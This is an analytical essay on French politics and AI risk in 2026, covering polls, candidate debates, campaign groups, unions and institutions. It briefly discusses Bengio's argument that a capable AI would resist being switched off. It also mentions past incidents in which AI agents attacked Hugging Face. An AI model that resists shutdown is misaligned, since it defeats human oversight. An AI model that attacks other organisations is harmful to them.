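One French pollster does include AI among the election issues people can choose. OpinionWay's *Troisième vague* (2026) is the third in a series of election polls for the business daily *Les Echos* and the station Radio Classique. On 13 and 14 October, 978 registered voters chose the issues that would count most for them in the first round of the presidential election. AI was chosen by 12%, tying with European integration for last place among fifteen issues.

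| Issue that will count most | All | La France insoumise | Socialists | Macron's camp | Les Républicains | Rassemblement National |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing power | 68% | 66% | 72% | 48% | 68% | 80% |
| Immigration | 42% | 15% | 23% | 30% | 72% | 72% |
| Employment | 33% | 47% | 31% | 23% | 32% | 31% |
| Social inequality | 32% | 73% | 34% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Environment | 28% | 47% | 45% | 28% | 23% | 14% |
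| AI | 12% | 9% | 6% | 21% | 8% | 13% |

The 12% is even weaker than it looks, because voters could choose several issues. The fifteen percentages add up to 539, so the average voter chose more than five issues. If they had chosen that many at random, each issue would have scored about 36%.

OpinionWay's second wave is dated 10 September, two days before Amodei called for slower progress, so the second and third waves allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In July, 10% of respondents ticked AI, as did 10% in early September and 12% in October. For random samples of this size, the margin of error on the last change is almost three points, so there may have been no rise. People also ticked more boxes in October than in September, and as a share of all boxes ticked, AI went from 2.0% to 2.2%.

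The share of French adults who named AI as an issue that would decide their vote changed by at most about five points, and quite possibly not at all, during a month that included Amodei's appeal, a poll in which most French people saw a risk to humanity, and Macron's speech beside the Pope. Even if everyone who named AI in October also saw at least a moderate risk of extinction, about half of French adults saw that risk but did not name AI.

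That is good evidence for the low-salience explanation, but people who name AI as a voting issue may not be worried about it. OpinionWay asked people which issues would count in their vote, without asking in which direction. Supporters of Macron's camp named AI most often, at 21%. Before the Paris summit, they were also the keenest to make AI an investment priority, so some of them presumably want more AI.

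The other weakness is that salience depends partly on what the parties do. A voter who is frightened of AI has little reason to call it a voting issue if no candidate offers anything different on it. Low salience may therefore be a result of the parties' silence on AI as well as a cause of it, and a single series of polls can't separate the two.

The groups that leaned most towards caution in the September poll were also following the campaign less closely, so candidates who listen mainly to engaged voters will hear less support for caution. In that poll, women were much less willing than men to put keeping up ahead of safety, and the youngest adults were the most favourable to a pause. OpinionWay found that 55% of voters were already following the campaign, but only 47% of women and 41% of people aged 18 to 24.

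### The same pattern in the United States

Americans are also alarmed by AI but give it low priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, held from 29 May to 3 June. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

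Voters could name only two issues, so it is unfair to say that those who left out AI "don't care" about it. In total, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters, then, believed in the danger and also made AI a priority. That is roughly 7% of the believers, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures shaky, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had hardly any effect on whether voters treated it as a leading political issue. About two thirds of those who did treat it as one had some other reason.

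The American 6% and the French 12% are not directly comparable, because the French were allowed more choices. If they had been limited to two, as the Americans were, and had kept the same proportions, AI would have scored between 4% and 5%. This conversion is crude, because people's first choices differ from their fifth, but it gives no reason to think that French voters attach more importance to AI than Americans did.

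Jain, who runs The Argument's political polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. Jain compares this to abortion. American polls already showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly ending it would hurt the Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. The poll partly supports this view. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

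If that is right, job losses are more likely than extinction risk to make AI a voting issue. Layoffs are visible and affect specific people, while in some extinction scenarios everything seems fine until the catastrophe. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs expressed concern that only a crisis would change how much the issue matters to voters.

### Polls about AI in the campaign

Two French polls with "AI" and either "presidential election" or "politics" in their titles are about AI as a tool that voters and candidates might use, not about AI policy.

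In Ifop's July poll for Le Laboratoire de la République, 86% of respondents feared that fake videos or recordings could influence the 2027 election result, and 81% did not trust political information produced by AI. 68% said they would ignore an AI's recommendation of the candidate closest to their views. Candidates who use AI in their campaigns also have some reason not to disclose it, since 45% of respondents said they would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who admitted doing so, and 6% more inclined.

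Ifop also asked an open-ended question about what came to mind when people thought of AI in the campaign. Fear and distrust were the most common response, at 35%. Only 5% mentioned AI's wider social, economic or environmental consequences, and 3% mentioned regulation or responsible use. Because the question was about the campaign, the answers are weak evidence of how much people care about regulation in general, but they do show that many people associate AI in the election with deepfakes.

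The other poll is the Ipsos bva survey that found 68% of the French had tried generative AI. Craplet, Lapointe and Zulfikarpasic ran it for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a think tank close to the Socialists, with interviews in December 2025, and reported the results in *IA et politique* (2026). A quarter of respondents had already asked an AI model about a politician or party. For the presidential election, 28% intended to use one to learn about the candidates' programmes and help them choose, and the figure was 65% among those aged 18 to 24.

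More than twice as many people planned to ask AI about the election as later said that AI would count in their vote. Together, the two polls provide a lot of information about labelling campaign videos, but none about whether voters want frontier models tested, slowed or paused.

### Why no party owns the worry

Political scientists use the term *issue ownership* for the idea that voters trust particular parties on particular subjects, so parties talk about the subjects on which voters already trust them. John Petrocik gave the theory its best-known form in 1996. On this view, parties debate common questions less than they compete over which questions matter, with the left emphasising inequality and the far right immigration.

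OpinionWay's figures show that AI divides party supporters much less than immigration or inequality does. Immigration mattered to 72% of Rassemblement National supporters and 15% of La France insoumise's, and the gap between them on inequality was almost as wide in the opposite direction. AI ranged only from 6% to 21%, and the groups at either end, the Socialists and Macron's camp, are close to each other in the political centre. French pollsters do not appear to have asked which party people trust most on AI, and these results don't indicate what the answer would be.

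A party can gain from a worry shared by every party's voters if it has spent years persuading people that it would solve the problem. Crime, like AI risk, is a valence issue, yet right-wing parties in many countries have a reputation for being tougher on it and gain when it dominates the news. French parties have had no time to build that kind of reputation on AI safety.

A pause is even harder for a party to campaign on, because it splits each party's voters roughly in half, according to the September poll. A leader who adopted it would risk annoying many of the party's own voters, with no obvious group of new voters to gain. Calling for tests on dangerous models would be safer, but nearly everyone agrees with that, so rivals could quickly copy it.

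The possible reward is small as well. If a share $s$ of voters might decide on an issue, and a party has a net lead of $d$ among them, its gain is at most about

$$G = s \times d.$$

With 12% of people selecting AI as an issue, a ten-point lead on it would bring a party 1.2 points of the vote. The same lead on purchasing power could bring 6.8 points. The real gains would be smaller in both cases, because most people who select an issue won't change their vote over it.

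Still, 1.2 points could matter in 2027. Sondagio's *Sondage présidentielle 2027* (2026), an average of seven pollsters' latest results, put Marine Le Pen at 33.9% in mid-November and Jean-Luc Mélenchon second at 18.6%. The contest for second place, which qualifies a candidate for the run-off on 2 May, was open. A poll that Boursorama reported on 20 November put the former prime minister Édouard Philippe ahead of Mélenchon if Philippe was the only candidate of the right and centre. If David Lisnard stood instead, Raphaël Glucksmann, the candidate of the Socialist and Place publique parties, would reach the run-off. A small group of committed voters could decide such a close race, but the 12% are not such a group, since some want AI restrained and others probably want it funded.

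### What the candidates say

The candidates talk about AI far more than its place in OpinionWay's list would suggest. In June they went to VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, and competed with promises about digital sovereignty, public procurement, protectionism and investment, according to Atlantico's *Start-up nation au banc d'essai VivaTech* (2026). By 1 October the subject had widened to include jobs and pensions, which Legouge (2026) listed alongside sovereignty and investment in *Qui financera l'IA française, qui en récoltera les gains ?*. Legouge also called AI a major subject of the race.

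In late September the main parties debated AI in Marseille, apparently at the event that AgoraVox's *Le grand débat IA de la Présidentielle depuis le festival AIM* (2026) presents as the first presidential debate devoted to AI. In *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*, published in the left-wing magazine *Regards*, Pillaud-Vivien (2026) wrote that the speakers agreed that AI was an opportunity with risks and that France had to invest, train people and be both competitive and sovereign. In this account, the left wanted more rules, while the right wanted to let entrepreneurs work.

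The international risks of AI did come up. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, proposed an international scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, the United Nations' climate body, in addition to his climate-style conferences and national authority. Manuel Bompard of La France insoumise also called for international regulation, and complained that France was not taking part in a UN working group that already had about twenty members. His complaint went further than Mélenchon's approval of a world authority because it accused the government of missing an existing opportunity.

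Sarah Knafo, of the far-right party Reconquête, thought AI could eliminate 800,000 civil service jobs and replace some care work, especially care work done by foreigners. Alexandre Loubet of the Rassemblement National wanted France to specialise in fields where it is already strong, such as robotics.

On 4 December, five candidates debated AI for nearly two hours on the news channel BFMTV. The setting was the Adopt AI summit in Paris (RTL's *Débat sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026)), whose name leaves little doubt about what its organisers want companies to do. Much of the argument was about civil servants, as LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) recounts:

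- Bruno Retailleau, of the conservative Les Républicains, called AI the remedy for bureaucracy. He would free nearly 300,000 posts, moving half of them to front-line work and leaving the other half empty as people retire.
- Philippe wanted to reorganise the state, starting with the courts, and reduce staff a little without dismissing anyone.
- Le Pen said ministries had too little AI and expected a considerable rise in productivity, but wanted more effective civil servants and no compulsory layoffs.
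- Glucksmann rejected job cuts and wanted to extend the funding of the welfare system to AI and robots, so that whoever profits from them contributes.

Gabriel Attal, another former prime minister under Macron, was the fifth. He gives AI a chapter of his programme, as Philippe does. Retailleau gives it 56 pages, according to Linternaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie* (2026). The others, including Mélenchon and Lisnard, who were not at the debate, had offered only occasional statements or a few measures by then. In Linternaute's summary, the right and centre want investment and the replacement of civil servants, while the left and the Rassemblement National want sovereignty, rules and protection for jobs.

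Glucksmann complained that the others were returning to "obsessions" from before AI. His complaint was fair, but it also applies to him. Retailleau would use AI to shrink the state, which conservatives already wanted, and Glucksmann would use it to fund the welfare system, which Socialists already wanted. This fits the theory of issue ownership, which predicts that when no party owns a new issue, each will link it to one it already owns. Loss of control over AI doesn't fit easily into any French party's programme, unlike jobs, taxes and public services, which have a place in all of them.

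Neither of two press accounts of the debate identified catastrophic risk as a main disagreement, though someone may well have mentioned it during the two hours. Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026) reported broad agreement on preparing for economic and social upheaval, but disagreement about how to achieve sovereignty and about Europe's role. *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (Loupia, 2026) reported that all five participants wanted "sovereign" AI but differed over taxing the technology and over European digital rules.

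Low salience is therefore only part of the explanation. Few voters would switch candidate over AI, which explains why candidates aren't punished at the polls but not why they said what they did. Only 8% of Les Républicains supporters called AI a voting issue, yet Retailleau wrote 56 pages about it. He could have given a few of those pages to the most dangerous models without losing much.

Voters also have no direct way to reward or punish Macron, who cannot stand for a third consecutive term. They can only judge the candidates from his camp, Attal and Philippe, and neither has to defend every decision he made as president. The change of president may affect AI policy more than public opinion of Macron does.

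AI had a larger place in the campaign in autumn 2026, but the clearest proposals about risk came from politicians who were unlikely to carry them out. The Socialists' primary ended before OpinionWay's October interviews, and Glucksmann, not Faure, is their candidate. If Glucksmann adopted Faure's proposal for an authority to assess AI systems, that would be a real change, because a contender for the run-off would then be proposing something his rivals had to accept or oppose.

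## How media, experts, campaign groups and institutions carry public concern

A public worry can reach the government even if no political party takes it up. Journalists can keep raising it, scientists can take it to ministers, and an organised group can make it hard to ignore. Since the 1970s, many sociologists who study social movements have argued that discontent is common but rarely leads to collective action, and that whether it does usually depends on who has staff, money and contacts. If they are right, French fear of AI had little effect because few people organised around it.

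### What the press passes on

Studies of the press outside France suggest that AI coverage focuses mostly on business. In 2018, the Reuters Institute at Oxford analysed 760 articles from six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities. In Canada, Guillaume Dandurand, Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge described AI in the established press as a "cold" controversy, meaning that coverage tended to calm it down.

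The French sociologists Maxime Crépel and Dominique Cardon studied English-language articles and found two kinds of alarm. Stories about "robots" describe autonomous machines that might exist in the future, while stories about "algorithms" criticise what existing software does to particular people. Algorithm stories are easier to make into political issues because they have a victim and a company to blame. Until OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, loss of control appeared almost entirely in robot stories.

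All three studies used articles published before ChatGPT was released, and none covered French newspapers. They make it plausible that the French press covers sovereignty and business at the expense of safety, but only a count of French articles could confirm it.

Some examples from the autumn of 2026 are suggestive, though they can't replace a count of the coverage. French outlets covered both Amodei's appeal and the poll on the destruction of humanity. When the presidential candidates debated AI in December, both the debate and the coverage were mostly about sovereignty, taxes and civil servants. The American political scientist Lance Bennett used the term *indexing* for reporters' tendency to present the range of opinion they find among leading politicians. If no major candidates disagree about frontier models, political reporters have no dispute to cover.

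More than six in ten people saw at least a moderate risk from AI, so the press can't have kept the danger from the public. It may have told them less about how a government could respond.

### The scientists whom ministers heard

Two of the best-known French-speaking AI researchers disagree sharply about AI's existential risk. Yann LeCun, who is French, and Yoshua Bengio, who was born in Paris and works in Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton. In 2023, LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". The same year, Bengio signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

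LeCun thinks language models, which learn from text, lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. He also argues that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate, which people have because of evolution, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet aircraft.

Bengio replies that a machine could be dangerous without wanting to dominate. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will want what its designers intended. The main disagreement is over whether engineers will be able to learn from their mistakes. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied each crash, but nobody could investigate a catastrophe that killed everyone. The attack on Hugging Face also weakens LeCun's first argument,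 because the agents that carried it out were built on language models, though it does not show that such systems could cause extinction.

The French government appointed LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to the AI Commission that called existential risks hypothetical in 2024. Other members included Arthur Mensch, Cédric O and Luc Julia, a co-creator of the voice assistant Siri and a frequent guest in the French media, whose best-known book is called *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). Bengio was not a member, but he chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had requested at Bletchley and received days before the Paris summit. The summit is better remembered for the €109 billion in AI investment than for the report.

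Some of this influence continued after LeCun left Meta and founded a company in Paris to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. In 2026, according to minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, the head of Parliament's science office wanted members to understand how world models would overtake or even replace large language models. Other researchers work on world models too, so the remark can't be traced to LeCun. But an office that expects today's models to be replaced may see controlling them as less urgent.

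The government's advisory council, the CIANum, has a similar membership. Its co-chairs are Anne Bouverot, who co-led the AI Commission and then prepared the Paris summit as Macron's envoy, and Guillaume Poupard of the telecoms company Orange. The CIANum also lists François Chollet among its members. Chollet, a French AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible, though his view may have changed since.

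The influence of advisers can explain why ministers felt comfortable calling the danger hypothetical. It does less to explain why Macron began to speak of losing control in September 2026, thirteen days after Amodei's appeal. Bengio had been giving similar warnings for three years. The heads of AI companies seem to have been harder to dismiss than scientists, although the summer's incidents had also made the warnings more believable.

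### Seven people and a few volunteers

CeSIA began as a teaching organisation. Its founding announcement gave its mission as reducing AI risks through education and information, and described accredited courses at the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective universities. Teaching is a good way to train researchers and officials, but it doesn't bring people out to protest. CeSIA's 2026 recruitment notice, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, did not even require applicants to speak French.

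In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors finance charitable projects, CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for a year, with $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for general expenses. The appeal is undated, so the group may have more money now. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, about sixty times as much, to Public First Action, a group that supports American candidates who favour AI safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, the American organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from a single donor in 2021.

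French campaigners could not copy Public First Action even if they had the money, because French law bars companies from financing parties or candidates. They can still lobby members of parliament, as the British group ControlAI does. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. In France, Pause IA relies mostly on volunteers, has held small demonstrations and has not won comparable support in parliament.

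Other French groups that monitor AI also have little money. In March 2026, a founder of the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, which tracks the software that public bodies use to make decisions, told a parliamentary inquiry that the group was run entirely by volunteers and had no funding, according to the Assemblée nationale. European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes funding for public-interest groups across Europe. Much larger sums go to building AI. Kahn (2025), in *France tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation*, reported on a $400 million fund for public-interest AI that France supported at the Paris summit.

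CeSIA has considerable access to the media and officials for its size. Segerie says the Red Lines appeal received more than 300 media mentions, including in *Le Monde*, and the support of ten former heads of state. At the Paris summit, CeSIA co-organised a safety symposium where Bengio spoke, and the final report of the summit's consultation cited the group eleven times. The group was also close to official diplomacy, as it joined the Paris Peace Forum in asking research funders where money for AI safety was lacking, in line with France's G7 programme. But governments can listen to CeSIA without fearing it, because it has too few members to threaten them with lost votes.

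The critics with more supporters mostly worry about harms other than AI escaping human control. Hiatus, a coalition that formed around the Paris summit, wants a "drastic limitation" of AI's use. According to heise online's *France*, Hiatus objects that AI speeds up ecological catastrophe, increases injustice and concentrates power. Someone who thinks AI is overrated may find it hard to campaign beside someone who thinks it could soon escape control, though both might vote for the same restrictions.

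### What unions and authors can do

French unions are stronger than their membership suggests. Only about one employee in ten belongs to a union, compared with more than one in five in Britain, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees. The law also requires companies to consult staff representatives about new technology, which gives unions a kind of power that no AI safety group has. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had started using them before that consultation was over.

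Unions use their power to address problems at work. In a leaflet, Solidaires, a left-wing union federation, attacks discrimination in hiring, the surveillance of welfare claimants, and scheduling software at the post office that ignores workers' health and safety. The most ambitious union demand appeared a month before the Paris summit in *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l’intérêt général* (Meyer and Tordeux Bitker, 2025), an official opinion of the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), a constitutional assembly in which unions, employers and associations advise the government. The opinion calls on unions and employers to negotiate a national agreement on AI and to involve workers in designing the systems they will use. It also calls for regular, independent and public audits run by the European AI Office. CeSIA included a similar measure in its poll more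 than a year later.

A separate CESE (2025) study described employees as very distrustful of AI. Parliament has taken up that worry. The Assemblée nationale reports that its social affairs committee, after several hearings, is starting a fact-finding mission on AI and work.

In the United States, Hollywood's screenwriters went further, striking for 148 days in 2023 and winning contract terms that stop studios from making them use AI. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress published its own draft law on AI at work in 2024. Neither the strike nor the draft law was about extinction, so French unions are not unusual in concentrating on jobs.

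Authors have been among the most effective French campaigners on AI. In spring 2026, Scam, which collects royalties for documentary makers and other authors, published *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative* (2026), urging the Assemblée to put a bill protecting human creators on its agenda. By November, the CIANum had drawn up a roadmap towards a market in which AI companies pay for licences, according to Burnod's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026).

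The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why groups like Scam have an advantage. Everyone benefits if the world avoids a catastrophe, including people who did nothing to help, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Organisations that already exist for another purpose avoid this problem because their members pay for a service, and that money also funds lobbying. Authors join Scam to collect their royalties, while nobody needs to join CeSIA or Pause IA for anything except AI safety.

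### What the CIANum asked, and what it did with the answers

The state has its own ways of collecting public concern. One was the CIANum's online consultation of December 2025 and January 2026. Its summary, Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique : quelles priorités pour 2026 ?* (2026), reports that three in four participants saw a danger to democracy. The answers in its own chart give an even higher total:

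| Effect of digital technology and AI on democracy | Share |
|---|---|
| A threat, but others are more important | 53% |
| The main threat | 31% |
| An opportunity | 12% |
| No effect | 4% |

The two threat answers add up to 84%. These figures don't measure French opinion, because the 6,122 participants chose to take part. Managers made up 45% of them and manual workers 0.4%, or about 25 people. The question also covered all digital technology, so many participants may have been thinking of social networks. It offered two threat answers but none for people who saw both a threat and an opportunity.

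The consultation is more useful for finding out what the state wanted to ask. Participants could choose from six economic and eight social subjects for the council to work on. None was loss of control or the safety of the most powerful models, so anyone who cared about those had to write them in under "other", and some did. When the council asked what the state should do, 602 people wrote their own answers, and about a quarter of these called for strict limits. A few wanted a moratorium on generative AI. One woman from the Haute-Garonne asked for an independent body to assess models and ban dangerous ones, which is close to what Olivier Faure proposed later that year.

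CIANum says it adopted the participants' priorities and uses them to guide its work. It admits the sample was skewed and promises to reach people offline next time. But its *Note d'intention* had already set out a programme covering work, dependence on foreign technology, child protection and reliable information, which CIANum would draw up with "political authorities" and then put to the public. Participants could therefore reorder these subjects more easily than add a new one.

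In a note on digital commons (software and data that anyone can share), the council cited its participants' wish for digital sovereignty to support a plan to reduce dependence on foreign platforms, according to ActuIA's *Digital sovereignty*. This was a fair use of their answers, and it also suited the government.

The council's main report of 2026, *Protéger sans empêcher*, came instead from a request by Le Hénanff, who asked the council in February to study generative AI and human vulnerabilities, with particular attention to children. The report, which followed 55 hearings, covers weakened thinking, emotional dependence, deepfakes and the effects on elections. It therefore takes up the consultation participants' fear for democracy, but loss of control is not among its three main findings. Nearly half the participants (46%) had wanted the council to bring citizens drawn by lot into its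 working groups, but the nine members of the commission for this report were specialists, including two professors of psychiatry as co-chairs.

Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports that one of the experts' 18 recommendations is for companies to assess the risks of consumer systems before putting them on the market. The best-known chatbots run on frontier models, so a rule intended to protect teenagers could also lead evaluators to examine the most powerful systems, depending on what they had to test for.

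The same article shows how reporting can understate public worry. It says that a quarter of the French have fears about generative AI, but the CIANum gives that figure only for users. In the digital barometer, just over half of all respondents distrusted AI.

### Who can decide, and for how long

Macron lost his absolute majority in parliament in 2022, but he kept control of the most visible parts of AI policy because summits, diplomacy and announcements of private investment do not need a vote. This leaves campaigners with few people to persuade, which can help or hurt them. In September 2026, Macron endorsed an international organisation in a speech, without a bill or a parliamentary debate.

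Below the president, officials changed often. France had four new prime ministers between January 2024 and September 2025, and Le Hénanff became AI minister only in October 2025. Michel Barnier's government lasted three months, less than the duration of the study she commissioned from the CIANum. Turnover also affected Parliament. Huguette Tiegna helped to write the science office's 2024 report on AI but lost her seat that July, so she could neither present nor sign it, according to the Assemblée nationale.

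The national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the state had budgeted €1.1 billion for its AI strategy in 2023–2025, a third less than it had announced. By the end of June 2025 it had used only 35% of that, or about €385 million, mainly because most programmes started slowly. The delays affected research, training and business adoption, all of which the government wanted. Budget problems may help explain why safety institutions are small, but not why ministers put adoption first.

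Authors have found it hard to get their bill through parliament, and groups without a bill are much further from a law. The government controls the agenda for two weeks in every four, and other bills compete for the remaining time. The authors' society Scam warned in April that a single amendment would make a final vote on its bill impossible, because the text would have to go back to the other chamber.

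Much of the power to regulate frontier models is in Brussels. The AI Act gives the European Commission the exclusive right to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so a French regulator cannot use the Act to fine OpenAI or Mistral for inadequate safety testing. The Commission's AI Office has over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. French voters therefore have to press their own government to press the Commission, and a French minister can truthfully reply that the decision is the Commission's.

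That reply has limits, because France found allies and got its way when it wanted to delay the high-risk rules. The EU's legal authority in this area makes influence slower and more expensive, which hurts a group of seven people more than it hurts a large company or a government.

### Does "quiet politics" fit?

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the American political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He found that managers of large companies usually got what they wanted as long as the subject stayed technical and voters ignored it. Politicians deferred to the managers' expertise, and much of the work took place in expert groups and informal talks. Once an issue became prominent, politicians had to think about voters, and business lost much of its advantage.

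Parts of French AI policy match this closely. Few voters follow AI as a political issue. Company heads sat on the AI Commission, and Cédric O campaigned on the AI Act while advising Mistral. The delay to the high-risk rules went through preparatory meetings in Brussels that hardly any voter could have followed. Officials knew the public was worried, since Chopard and colleagues mention the fear for jobs at the start of their Treasury paper, but they had little reason to expect consequences for ignoring it.

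Other parts of the story don't fit this explanation. Macron promoted his AI investments openly rather than quietly, announcing them on television and inviting world leaders to Paris to hear about them. He had wanted a French AI industry since 2018, five years before Mistral existed, so the company did not need to persuade him. Business also lost an important quiet fight when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models became binding.

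Culpepper measured an issue's prominence by its press coverage, which in his cases went together with its importance to voters. AI is in the news every day, yet only 12% of French voters said it would count in their choice of president. The coverage gives politicians a reason to talk about AI, as the candidates do, but with few votes at stake they have little reason to take risks over it. Quiet politics therefore explains the details of French regulation better than it explains the government's general enthusiasm.

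### Comparing the explanations

The fairest comparison is between different worries about AI within France, because they all faced the same president, parliament and press. Authors' concerns led to a bill and a roadmap for licensing. Fears for jobs led to parliamentary hearings and a mission, and concern for child protection led to an expert report and a presidential call for a ban. By the end of November 2026, fear of losing control of frontier models had led to a speech and a voluntary declaration. Royalty societies, unions or children's charities backed the worries that advanced furthest, which supports the view that organisation matters most.

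Even with ten times CeSIA's budget, campaigners would have faced two problems besides organisation. France can change its own rules for schools and workplaces without waiting for Washington, but the frontier AI companies are mostly American and Brussels enforces the European law on their models. Present harms are also easier to show on television than future ones.

Press coverage is probably the weakest explanation, since most people had heard enough about AI to be afraid. The choice of experts does more to explain what ministers believed than why voters put little pressure on them. Unstable governments and tight budgets slowed all policymaking, including the policies ministers liked best.

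The one clear shift in the French position came from outside these domestic channels, after American executives asked for a slowdown and von der Leyen agreed. Campaigners had done some of the preparatory work, and diplomats already knew the ideas of red lines and independent testing. But campaigners had not built a French constituency that would notice if Macron or his successor reversed the shift.
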